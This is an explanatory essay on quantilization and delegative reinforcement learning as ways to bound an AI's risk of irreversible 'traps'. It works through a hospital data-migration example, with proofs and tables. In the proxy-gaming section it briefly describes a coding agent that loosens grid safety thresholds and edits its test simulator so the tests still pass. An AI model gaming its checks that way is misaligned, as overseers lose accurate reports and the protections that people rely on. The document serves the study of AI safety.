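# Quantilizing over a human's policy: how it bounds the risk of traps, and when an AI should take control

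## A human and an AI at the same controls

Under quantilization, an AI chooses at random among the better-looking actions that a human in its place might have taken, which limits how far it strays from human behaviour. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics of machine learning, later used a variant for a human and an AI who share one set of controls, where the AI decides at each step whether to make the next move or leave it to the human. Both Taylor's and Kosoy's work mainly concerns mistakes that nobody can undo.

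Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, describes the shared controls as a keyboard whose keys the human can press directly and the AI can press through a software interface. At each step, the AI either acts or delegates, which means it lets the human choose the next action. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, treats delegation as an extra action available to the AI. When the AI delegates, the human picks one of the ordinary actions, which affects the world just as it would have if the AI had chosen it. The AI then sees both the human's choice and its result.

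This approach depends heavily on the human and the AI having the same possible actions. Byrnes contrasts a shared keyboard with a human and a robot cooking onion soup together, each moving its own arms at the same time. It is awkward to ask what the human would have done with the robot's arm, but at a shared keyboard it makes sense to ask how likely the human was to type any command the AI is considering.

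Suppose that an engineer is moving a hospital's patient records to a new system, with an AI on the same terminal. The migration rewrites the records in place, so if it damages a record, the only intact copy is in the hospital's single backup. One command she might plausibly type deletes old disk images to free storage, and the backup is one of those images. The images have similar names and she works long days, so in any given hour there is a 0.1% chance that she deletes the backup by mistake.

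A *policy* is a complete rule for acting, which *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines as a probability distribution over actions given everything that has happened so far. A policy includes slips and habits as well as intentions. The *baseline policy* is the engineer's own, meaning how likely she would be to take each action if the AI left her alone. It might give a 30% chance that she spends the next hour copying radiology files, a 20% chance that she checks yesterday's batch, and a 0.1% chance that she wipes the backup. The AI has to estimate these probabilities, mostly by watching her work.

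*Regret* is the difference between the score an agent can expect in some environment and the score the best policy for that environment would get. An ordinary mistake adds a fixed amount to regret. If the engineer copies a batch in the wrong format, she loses an hour, which is almost nothing as a share of a long job. Kosoy defines a *trap* as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow in proportion to time, however well the agent behaves afterwards. Deleting the backup leads into a trap, and so does crashing a car, because nothing anyone does later can make up for the loss.

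A person is *calibrated* when the probabilities she states match the frequencies with which things happen. If the engineer puts the risk of disaster at 0.1% for each of many thousands of hours, about one in a thousand of those hours should end in disaster. Byrnes shows that if a person is calibrated about traps and gives herself a 99% chance of getting through the next hour without failing, her own policy leads into a trap in that hour with a probability of at most 1%. Her estimate can then be used in place of a measured frequency, which nobody could safely obtain because measuring it directly would mean letting her work until the backup is gone. For now, we assume that the engineer's 0.1% is correct.

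### Trial and error where there are traps

Machines usually learn a task by trying things and keeping what works. Kosoy gives a small example where this fails. An agent has two actions, *a* and *b*. It earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes *a*, but if it ever takes *b*, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has no safe first move. Whatever algorithm it follows, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

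*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An action that nobody has tried might be the best one available or might be ruinous, so there is reason both to try it and to avoid it.

Nearly all of learning theory avoids the problem of traps by assuming that no single mistake does too much harm, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Some proofs assume that the agent can get from any state back to any other. Others reset it to the start after each episode, as a video game does. Another option is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent stuck in a trap is doing perfectly well, because nothing it could do there would help.

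According to Kosoy, algorithms whose guarantees rest on random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen and colleagues proved a broader result about agents that are guaranteed to end up optimal in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an environment that has followed one pattern for a million steps might still change. So for any event, either the event happens or the agent reaches a point after which it never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then with probability 1 the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated.

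The theorem assumes that the environment never offers near-perfect reward forever (an agent that found this could stop exploring). It also doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, and an agent with a weaker guarantee can avoid it. The hospital's problem is simpler in any case, because the deletion command is on the agent's list of things to try, and trying it once is enough to do the damage.

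The agent therefore needs some knowledge of the dangers before it meets them. Kosoy observes that for any task a person can do, somebody already has that knowledge, and the problem is to get it into the algorithm. The engineer knows a lot about which commands are dangerous, but she could hardly write it all down. Delegation is one way to pass it on. *Delegative reinforcement learning* is Kosoy's name for methods in which an AI learns which actions are safe, partly from the choices a human makes when the AI delegates to them.

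### Why the top score deserves suspicion

Now suppose the AI doesn't need to experiment because it already predicts well what each command will do. It still needs a way to rank commands, and nobody can write down everything a hospital cares about. MIRI's 2015 example was a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market and includes nothing about avoiding a crash. In practice, the AI ranks its options by an imperfect measure called a *proxy score*. For the migration, this might be the number of records copied by the end of the hour.

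*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines the "proxy gap" as the difference between an output's true value and its proxy score. This gap may do little harm until the AI uses the score to select outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example of this, in which a system produces one of three outputs. The score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, on which the third output does very well.

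| Output | How often the system produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the system's ordinary outputs, the score has a correlation of about 0.88 with true quality, so it is a good guide, and the average quality is 0.743. Always choosing the highest-scoring output does much worse than no selection at all, because it gives the third output every time, with a quality of 0.4. The system ordinarily produces that output one time in fifty.

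An option can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high, and the more options an AI compares, the more chances there are for an overrated one to win. Statisticians call the resulting disappointment the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, measured it in a simulation of refugee placement where no assignment of refugees to cities could raise employment above what random assignment gives. They fitted a predictive model, chose the assignment it rated highest, and used the same model to evaluate the result. The apparent gain of around 60% was entirely spurious.

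The usual checks on such a model do not prevent the curse. Bastani and colleagues show that it can occur even when the model is accurate on held-out data, stable and calibrated, because a small bias on the cases the data cover can become a large one on the cases the optimizer selects. In their simulation, the worst that could happen was that an option fell short of what the model predicted. The same error does much more harm when one of the options is a trap.

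In the hospital example, the deletion command frees storage, which speeds up the copying and raises the hour's count of records above what any other command the engineer might type would produce. The count is a fair guide to ordinary commands, but it is about as wrong as it could be on this one. An AI that maximizes the count is certain to give the command, whereas the engineer would have given it in one hour out of a thousand.

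Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this is the general pattern for very capable agents that pursue a fixed goal about outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do anything like this, since it would struggle even to get a code change accepted. The engineers could patch the score against this trick once they spotted it, but Marklund and colleagues prove, for their model, that a score safe against all such tricks would have to contain an impractical amount of information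 about what people want. The main version of the proof makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and a second version only partly relaxes it.

Maximizing a proxy does not always end badly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) presents results in which the outcome depends on whether extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the score. If they are, a very high score is still mostly a sign of real merit, and optimizing harder keeps helping. As extreme errors become the more common of the two, optimizing harder becomes useless and then harmful. But a trap that scores well is an extreme error, and nobody can tell from a list of scores whether there is a trap near the top.

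### The two extremes

If the AI always delegates, it is exactly as safe and as useful as the engineer, so the hospital gains nothing by installing it. The engineer's risk of 0.1% an hour comes to about 3.9% over a forty-hour week if the hours are independent. Kosoy illustrates the reward lost by always delegating with a case in which every action is harmless, some earn more reward than others, and the human picks among them at random. An AI that always defers to this human keeps losing the difference in reward between the average action and the best one.

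The AI could instead always maximize. It then gets the highest available score every hour, but the harm has no bound. The engineer's caution gives no protection, because a pure maximizer ignores how rarely she would give a command. It would delete the backup even if her chance of doing so were one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

There is some reason to expect an intermediate amount of optimization to do better. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy that carries very little information about what people want can improve on uninformed behaviour, provided that the agent optimizes it only gently and is penalized for drifting from where it started. They call this Goldilocks' law. It establishes that a suitable proxy and degree of optimization pressure exist, but not how to find them. Because it concerns the average result, it does not bound the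 chance of a catastrophe.

If the AI may depart from what the engineer would have done, but only to a limited extent, she and the hospital would want numbers for how much better the migration can go and how far the chance of losing the backup rises above 0.1% an hour.

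## Learning from the human which actions are traps

In delegative reinforcement learning, the AI may take any action the engineer might take in the same situation, however rarely she would take it, but no others. Kosoy proved that an AI following roughly this rule gets close to the best possible score if it runs long enough, even in a world with traps. The proof assumes that the human, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, never enters a trap.

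### Safe actions and the long run

The proof needs an exact test for whether an action leads into a trap. Kosoy discounts future rewards, so a reward *n* steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now, where γ is slightly less than 1. The agent's horizon, H = 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter to it, and dividing the total discounted reward by H gives a score between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the best score the agent can expect from there on. As H grows, this value approaches a limit, the state's long-run value. An action is safe if, on average, it preserves as much long-run value as any other available action.

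Wasting an hour on the wrong file format therefore passes the test, while deleting the backup fails it. Because the test uses averages, a command that destroys the backup one time in a thousand slightly lowers the long-run value, so it also counts as unsafe whenever the engineer has an alternative without that risk.

### How the AI decides when to delegate

The AI starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which has to be true. Each hypothesis describes both how the world responds to actions and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. The AI gives them all the same probability and then works as follows:

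1. It divides time into intervals of T steps. At the start of each interval it draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and plans to act as would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each step, it checks the planned action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the AI takes it. If there is even one under which she never would, the AI delegates.
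3. It observes the result, along with the advisor's choice if it delegated, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. It strikes out any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
5. If it strikes out the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that pass the check, and delegates when there are none.

Drawing a hypothesis and acting on it is an established method called posterior sampling, to which Kosoy added the check. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, an action passes only if the real advisor might take it, and by assumption the advisor takes only safe actions. The AI keeps to actions that it is fairly confident the advisor could take in that state, but it doesn't need to have seen the advisor take them. Kosoy made this point to correct Byrnes, who had described the AI as restricted to actions it had seen.

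Suppose the AI is considering whether to compact the hospital's database during the migration. Under one hypothesis, compacting is harmless and speeds up the copying, and the engineer does it in a tenth of her hours. Under the other, it garbles the records beyond repair, and she never does it. The AI gives each hypothesis a probability of 50% and sets η at 1%. Whenever it draws the harmless hypothesis, it plans to compact, but it delegates to the engineer because she would never compact under the harmful hypothesis. If she compacts, the probability of the harmful hypothesis drops to zero. If she goes 44 delegated hours without compacting, the probability of the harmless hypothesis falls below 1% and the AI rules it out. Even if compacting is harmless, there is about a 1% chance that she goes that long without doing it, but then the only loss is slower copying.

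The threshold lets the AI take calculated risks. Without it, the AI would have to keep delegating as long as any hypothesis, however far-fetched, implied that the advisor would never take the planned action. The drawback is that the AI may discard the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N−1).

The AI delegates when its remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so her choice is evidence about which hypothesis is right. Because it learns from each delegation, it can't keep delegating at the same rate forever. Suppose the advisor's probability of taking an optimal action is always greater than *p*. The AI's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N, and each delegation reduces it on average by at least the order of ηp. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of the order of ln N/(ηp).

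### How much the AI loses while it learns

Averaged over the hypotheses, Kosoy's bound on regret is

regret ≤ C × [ ηN + τ/T + √(T ln N / (ηH)) + (T ln N / (η²H)) × (1/p + A) ]

where A is the number of actions, τ measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost, and C is a constant. Each term covers a different kind of loss.

| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | The AI strikes out the true hypothesis |
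| τ/T | An interval ends in a state that is safe but worse than the best policy would have reached |
| √(T ln N / (ηH)) | The AI follows a wrong hypothesis while it is still learning |
| (T ln N / (η²H)) × (1/p + A) | The AI delegates, and the advisor does something less than optimal |

Longer intervals reduce the second term and increase the last two. A lower threshold makes it less likely that the AI discards the truth, but it also means more delegation. Kosoy balances these by letting η shrink in proportion to H^(−1/4) and T grow in proportion to H^(1/4). Regret is then at most a constant times

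[ N⁶ × ln N × (1/p + A) × (τ + 1) ]^(1/4) × H^(−1/4)

whichever hypothesis is true, and the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). A horizon 16 times as long halves the bound on regret and doubles the number of delegations, so the share of steps on which the AI delegates falls to an eighth.

Kosoy's theorem is best read as a proof that learning among traps is possible at all. Its bound depends so steeply on N, the number of hypotheses, that doubling N takes a horizon about 64 times as long to offset. With a thousand hypotheses and every other factor set to 1, the bound rules nothing out until the horizon passes 10¹⁸ steps. Kosoy told Byrnes that the result can be generalized to depend on the dimension of the set of hypotheses instead of their number, which would help if the hypotheses form a simple family. The AI must also fix η and T in advance for a particular horizon. Plaut and colleagues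 point out that updating the probabilities is intractable without strong assumptions such as a finite list of hypotheses.

### How good the advisor has to be

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, calls an advisor *sane* if, in every state, she takes only safe actions and has more than some minimum probability *p* of taking an optimal one. This requirement is much weaker than the one in an earlier version of the method, where the optimal action had to be the one the advisor was most likely to choose. The new version also lets the AI see the reward, which only the advisor could see before. Its bound on total regret is somewhat worse, growing as H^(3/4) instead of H^(2/3).

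The assumption that the advisor sometimes takes an optimal action is fairly mild, but it can let the AI do much better than the advisor. Suppose the migration has forty stages and the engineer has a one in ten chance of picking the best command at each. Her chance of getting all forty right is one in 10⁴⁰, but an AI that has learned which command is best at each stage can choose it every time. The assumption fails if the engineer doesn't know the best method and would never type it. The AI then can't use that method, and the bound on regret no longer applies. The argument that the AI avoids traps doesn't depend on this assumption.

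It does depend on the advisor having exactly zero probability of taking an unsafe action in every state. Our engineer is not sane in Kosoy's sense, because she has a 0.1% chance an hour of deleting the backup. Kosoy concedes in a 2017 post that the requirement is unrealistic for humans.

The same assumption supports a guarantee against corruption, a kind of trap in which the human's reports become unreliable because something has manipulated her or tampered with the channel. In the 2017 post, the advisor has to be sane only while she is uncorrupted, but her own actions must never lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupted one. The proof then treats every corrupted state as a dead end with a reward of zero, whatever the tampered channel reports, so the AI has nothing to gain by going there. According to MIRI, the general protection from traps also covers harmful changes that the AI might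 make to itself. But the guarantee against corruption would not cover an engineer who might click on a convincing phishing email, because her own action could lead the system into a corrupted state.

Michael Cohen raised a different objection in a comment on the 2017 post. One of the proofs assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state and discards any that are not. Cohen pointed out that this might leave only a single state, and he suspected that the result covers only environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Such environments have no traps, so if he is right, the theorem does not apply to any environment that has them.

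This objection seems mistaken. The proof requires a path from the start to every state, but not a path back, so it discards only states the agent could never have entered. In Kosoy's example with the actions *a* and *b*, the agent can reach the trap from the start in one step, so the trap stays in the analysis even though the agent can never leave it.

### Dangers that the human cannot stop alone

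Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Suppose the disk holding the hospital's backup is failing and has a small chance of dying each hour. Every hour of delay then reduces long-run value. To count as sane, the engineer would have to immediately take the best possible steps to save the backup, so she would have little need for an AI.

MIRI mentions a variant, left out of the 2019 paper, in which the AI can avert catastrophes that the advisor could not avert alone. The variant divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and safe ones, where somebody has averted it. In the dangerous states, the advisor may run a small risk δ at each step. In the safe states, she has to be sane in the same sense as before.

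Kosoy's example works like a bomb with a keypad. The code has *n* binary digits, and at every step the bomb has a small chance, on the order of 1/n⁵, of going off. The advisor presses keys at random, but if the right code appears on the display, she recognizes it and has some fixed chance of confirming it. Alone, she would need around 2ⁿ steps to find it, so as the code gets longer, the chance that the bomb goes off first approaches 1. The AI starts with a fixed number of candidate codes. It can type one in about *n* steps and then delegate to the advisor to see whether she confirms it, so its chance of failing approaches 0 as the code gets longer.

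The bound on the AI's chance of failure shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so for a code of 10,000 digits the bound is still about 0.1 times a constant. The AI also needs a short list of candidates to start with. Still, the example shows that it may be enough for an advisor to recognize a solution, even if she has no realistic chance of finding it herself.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

More recent work drops the list of hypotheses and allows for human mistakes. In a 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, an agent faces a new situation at each step and can either act or ask a mentor, who then shows what she would do. The payoff of an action is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The agent never observes these payoffs, since in real life people see only whether a disaster happened,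 not how likely it was. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run minus its own.

To act without asking, the agent has to apply what it learned in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss of safety is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

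This isn't enough by itself. They prove that if the agent's rate of asking falls toward zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning that catastrophe becomes almost certain even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, each with its own right action, so an answer in one region doesn't help in another. The agent never asks in most regions and has to guess there. Because the regions are small, each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long run the risks add up to near certainty.

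The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule simple enough that ordinary learning methods could learn it in settings where mistakes are harmless. The agent uses such a method to predict the mentor's action. If the mentor gave that same action when asked in a similar enough situation before, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks. The learning method keeps wrong predictions rare, and the similarity rule limits the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, both the total extra risk and the rate of asking approach zero.

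How long this takes depends on *d*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. In the 2025 version of the result, Plaut and colleagues show that the number of questions over H steps grows no faster than H^((2d+1)/(2d+2)). Leaving out constants, that is about 3% of a million steps if *d* is 1, and more than half of them if *d* is 10. A hospital's computer system surely takes more than ten numbers to describe, so unless there is a much more compact description, the engineer would be answering questions for most of the migration.

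The 2024 paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe and left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward. The 2025 paper proves that an agent can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor would, in environments with irreversible changes, no resets and infinitely many states. Kosoy's AI can approach the best possible score with a mediocre advisor, but only if the advisor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to take risks, but because their guarantee is relative to her reward, it is worth little if she is sure to cause a disaster eventually. In the 2024 paper, they suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no reliably safe mentor.

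*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain when an action might do unlimited harm. It proves two impossibility results about when caution is necessary and how far it can help, and gives a cautious algorithm whose average regret goes to zero if the situations always come from the same distribution. Abstaining is little help when a task has to be finished, such as a hospital's migration.

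### Russian roulette

Byrnes gives an example in which Kosoy's AI delegates to a human who does take risks, and she uses her turn to play Russian roulette. Because she survives, the AI might then sign her up for the game again and again.

This happens because, on every hypothesis the AI considers, the advisor never takes an unsafe action. Any hypothesis on which the game is unsafe therefore assigns zero probability to her playing it. Once she plays, Bayes' rule eliminates all such hypotheses, and the AI becomes certain that the game is harmless. But with one bullet in six chambers, ten more rounds would have about an 84% chance of killing her.

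The engineer's mistakes could mislead the AI in the same way. Suppose that in one hour out of 25 she deletes a disk image without checking what it is, and that one in forty of these images is the backup. Her risk of deleting the backup is then 0.1% an hour. The AI sees her delete an unchecked image, nothing bad happens, and the freed storage speeds up the copying. If the AI then does the same every hour, the risk rises to 2.5% an hour. Over a forty-hour week, the chance of losing the backup rises from 3.9% to about 64%, although the AI has only done what the engineer sometimes does herself.

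The engineer is fairly safe because she seldom deletes images without looking. Kosoy's check doesn't use this information, because it depends only on whether she might take an action, not on how often. But if the AI took each action exactly as often as she does, the hospital would gain no more than if the AI always delegated to her. Kosoy later proposed a variant of quantilization that limits how much more often the AI can take any action than the engineer does. The calculation then includes a number for the engineer's own risk, which delegative reinforcement learning had assumed to be zero.

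## Quantilization and its bound on traps

A quantilizer takes only actions the engineer might take, and it can make each one at most a fixed number of times more likely than it was for her. Jessica Taylor's 2015 rule has one setting, the *fraction* φ, which is the share of the baseline policy's probability that the AI keeps. If φ is 10%, the AI chooses at random from the best-scoring tenth of what the engineer might do, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely.

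### How a quantilizer chooses

The AI needs the engineer's probability of giving each command and a proxy score for each. It then works as follows:

1. It ranks the commands from the highest score to the lowest, using the expected score where the result is uncertain.
2. It goes down the list, adding up the engineer's probabilities until they reach φ.
3. It discards everything below that point. If a command straddles the cut-off, the AI keeps only as much of its probability as it needs to reach φ.
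4. It divides the probabilities it has kept by φ, so that they add up to 1, and draws a command at random.

Several commands may tie at the cut-off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines quantilization so that tied commands share the remaining probability in proportion to how likely they were under the baseline.

Suppose the engineer has six possible commands for the next hour, and the score is the number of records copied by the end of it.

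| Command | Engineer's probability | Proxy score | Quantilizer, φ = 10% | Quantilizer, φ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete disk images, including the backup | 0.1% | 9,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Pause the search index and copy | 4.9% | 8,000 | 49% | 90% |
| Copy lab results | 10% | 7,000 | 50% | 0% |
| Copy radiology files | 30% | 5,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Copy scanned letters | 35% | 4,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Check yesterday's batch | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

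When φ is 10%, the first two commands account for 5 percentage points, so the AI takes the other 5 from the lab results. Dividing by 0.1 gives the probabilities in the fourth column. The engineer's average score is 4,001 records an hour. The quantilizer averages 7,510 when φ is 10% and 8,100 when φ is 1%.

If φ is 100%, the AI imitates the engineer. As φ shrinks, the AI comes closer to always choosing the best-scoring command that she might give. In this table, it always chooses that command when φ is 0.1%, because the deletion command then fills the whole top fraction, so the AI is certain to delete the backup.

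### The bound on traps

Write B(a) for the engineer's probability of taking action *a*, Q(a) for the quantilizer's, and ε for the *baseline risk*, the probability that the engineer alone falls into a trap in the period considered. The proof takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/φ for every action *a*

Q(trap) = sum of Q(a) over the traps ≤ sum of B(a)/φ over the traps = ε/φ

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the first line from the definition. Q(a) is B(a)/φ for actions above the cut-off and zero for actions below it. For the action at the cut-off, the AI divides at most B(a) by φ, so Q(a) is at most B(a)/φ. The second line sums the first over all the actions that lead into traps. Under this *ratio bound*, no event becomes more than 1/φ times as likely as under the baseline policy. Kosoy uses the same formula for corruption, with ε as the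 probability that the human's own policy leads to it.

The bound still holds when an action leads into a trap only some of the time, because each term in the sum is then multiplied by the same chance of disaster on both sides. In the earlier example, the engineer deleted an unchecked disk image in one hour out of 25, and an AI that did so every hour ran a risk of 2.5% an hour. A quantilizer with φ at 10% would do it in at most 40% of hours, which limits the hourly risk to 1%.

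The proof makes no assumption about the score, so the bound holds even if the score is badly wrong or was designed to favour traps. The bound also doesn't depend on how finely the AI divides up the options. If deleting the backup is split into a thousand slightly different options, their total baseline probability is still 0.1%, so the AI picks one of them with probability at most 1% when φ is 10%.

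The actual risk depends on where the traps rank. If they are all in the top fraction, the risk is exactly ε/φ, as it is in both quantilizer columns of the table. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, the AI's risk is the same as the engineer's, and if they all rank below the top fraction, it is zero. The worst case is realistic, since the deletion command is both a trap and the highest-scoring command.

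When φ is no larger than ε, the bound is at least 100% and gives no guarantee. For a given limit on risk, the AI can select more strongly when the person is safer. The engineer's hourly risk of 0.1% leaves some room for selection, but for a colleague with a risk of 5%, even a φ of 10% would allow a risk of up to 50%.

### Why no other rule does better in the worst case

Taylor stated the guarantee in terms of cost, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, measured as a non-negative number. According to MIRI, Taylor shows that sampling from the top 10% has an expected cost at most ten times the baseline's, and sampling from the top 1% at most a hundred times. The bound on traps is the special case in which a trap has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0.

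Suppose the hospital considers losing the backup as bad as losing 100,000 copied records, and there are no other hidden harms. The engineer's expected hidden harm is then equivalent to losing 100 records an hour. With φ at 10%, the quantilizer's expected hidden harm can be at most 1,000 records an hour, and in the table it is exactly 1,000.

Taylor also proved that when we know only a non-negative cost's expected value under the baseline, no rule achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer with the same worst-case cost.

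To see why, imagine an opponent who knows how likely the AI is to take each action, but not which one it will draw. The opponent can assign hidden costs to any actions, as long as the engineer's expected cost is a known amount *k*. To make the AI's expected cost as high as possible, the opponent puts all the cost on *a*\*, the action whose probability the AI has raised by the largest factor, *t*. The opponent sets the cost of *a*\* to k/B(a\*), where B(a\*) is the engineer's probability of taking it, and the cost of every other action to zero. The engineer's expected cost is then *k*, and the AI's is *tk*.

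The largest increase in any action's probability therefore determines the worst-case harm. If the AI might take an action that the engineer never would, the harm has no limit, because the opponent can make that action as harmful as they like without changing her average harm.

Suppose the largest permitted increase in an action's probability is a factor of 1/φ. A quantilizer earns the highest score within that limit by giving the best-scoring action all the probability it is allowed, then doing the same for the next-best action, until the probabilities add up to 1.

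The theorem covers every place the danger could be, so it can seem wrong when we know where the danger is. An AI that always paused the search index would score 8,000 and never delete the backup, so in our table it beats the quantilizer with φ at 10% on both score and safety. But suppose pausing the index were the dangerous action, perhaps because doctors in the emergency department could then no longer find patients' allergies. The engineer pauses it in 4.9% of hours, so the AI would pause it about 20.4 times as often. A quantilizer with φ at 4.9% has the same maximum increase and scores slightly more, about 8,020.

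The imagined opponent represents complete ignorance about which actions have hidden costs. An AI that knew deletion was a trap should rule it out. If it knew how the score's errors were distributed, it could calculate which rank had the best expected result and always choose an action of that rank instead of choosing at random. But a small mistake about the distribution could lead to a very bad choice.

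Discarding the top 1% of the engineer's commands and sampling from the 10% just below would make sense only if the AI had reason to think that errors were concentrated at the very top. This would exclude the deletion command in our table, but without such a reason, a trap could just as well lie below the new cutoff. The AI would then have given up the best-scoring commands without improving the worst case.

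Randomness matters because the opponent can easily target an AI that always takes the same action. Carey points out that the problem is most severe when the possible actions form a continuum, like the angles of a steering wheel. The human has zero probability of choosing any exact angle, so any rule that always picks one has no limit on its worst-case cost. This includes rules that score each action, add a bonus for resembling the human, and choose the action with the highest total.

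The same theorem bounds the average error in the score. If the score overstates true value by *k* on average when the engineer chooses, it does so by at most *k*/φ on average when a quantilizer chooses.

### When the score also leaves out benefits

The optimality theorem assumes that the score leaves out only harms. In the table, checking yesterday's batch copies no records, so neither quantilizer ever does it. If the engineer's checks catch damaged files, the hospital loses a benefit that the score omits.

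Carey extends the theorem to such cases by treating true value as the score plus an unscored part, which can be positive or negative. We know only that the unscored part's average under the baseline is at least −*k* and that its value for a single action stays within any given limits.

| Limits on the unscored part | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above *c* | Quantilize, with a suitable φ | Quantilizer's score − k/φ − c(1−φ)/φ |
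| Never below −*c*, with no upper limit | Maximize or imitate | Highest score − c, or baseline's score − k |
| No limits | Imitate | Baseline's score − k |

The first case includes Taylor's original theorem, where *c* is zero. If *k* is 100 records and φ is 10%, the quantilizer guarantees 7,510 − 1,000 = 6,510 records an hour, while imitating the engineer guarantees only 3,901.

If an action can have unscored benefits worth up to 500 records, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by another 4,500, to 2,010, and imitation becomes the better choice. The engineer's average of −100 may then include much larger harms that her good work usually offsets. A quantilizer could make those harms ten times as likely while dropping all the good work.

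When harms have a limit and benefits do not, quantilizing offers a worse guarantee than either maximizing or imitating. If even the worst outcome is tolerable, the AI might as well take the best-scoring action. If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, any departure from the baseline can be arbitrarily bad. The opponent can put a huge harm on an action the AI takes more often than the engineer does, and keep the engineer's average the same by putting an offsetting benefit on an action the AI takes less often.

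In *When to use quantilization*, Carey (2019) thinks that a fully general, autonomous AI is best modelled without limits, because its actions could have enormous good or bad consequences. MIRI likewise reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Quantilization is more promising when a modest improvement on a person is enough, the score or the person's behaviour reflects everything important, and the AI does not make large unseen benefits rarer. A record migration might meet these conditions if the hospital counted checks as well as copies.

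The ratio bound on traps holds in all three cases. It limits the probability of falling into a trap, rather than an average in which good results elsewhere could offset the harm. But the hospital may lose the assurance that the AI's work is worth more than the engineer's.

### Drawing several commands and keeping the best

GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. The exact rule is hard to apply at a terminal, where nobody can list every command the engineer might type or calculate each one's probability. A simple substitute is *best-of-n sampling*, in which developers train a model to imitate her, draw *n* commands from it, score each one, and carry out the best.

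The AI can only fall into a trap if at least one of its draws is a trap. Each draw avoids the traps with probability 1−ε, so if the model imitates the engineer accurately,

trap risk ≤ 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ

If the baseline risk is 1%, drawing five commands raises it to at most 4.9%, and it reaches that bound when the traps outscore everything else. When the baseline risk ε is small, the formula is close to *n* times ε, so drawing *n* commands gives nearly the same worst-case risk of a trap as an exact quantilizer with φ = 1/*n*.

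With φ at 20%, an exact quantilizer makes every action in the top fifth five times as likely as it is under the human's policy, and never takes any other action. Best-of-5 makes only the very top action nearly five times as likely. It makes an action at the 80th percentile about twice as likely, and one at the median about 0.3 times as likely. Under best-of-5, the AI chooses from outside the top fifth about a third of the time, and from the bottom half about one time in 32.

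As the optimality theorem implies, best-of-n sampling performs somewhat worse than the exact quantilizer. The exact quantilizer's choice is at the 90th percentile on average, and best-of-5's is at the 83rd. Best-of-9 reaches the 90th percentile, but it can make an action almost nine times as likely instead of five. In the hospital example, best-of-10 averages about 7,015 records an hour and the exact quantilizer averages 7,510, with about a 1% chance of deleting the backup in both cases.

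Best-of-n has a small advantage in that its bound stays below 100% whenever the baseline risk does. If the engineer's risk were 10%, an exact quantilizer with φ at 5% might be certain to fall into a trap, while best-of-20 would fall into one at most 88% of the time. That risk would still be too high for most hospitals.

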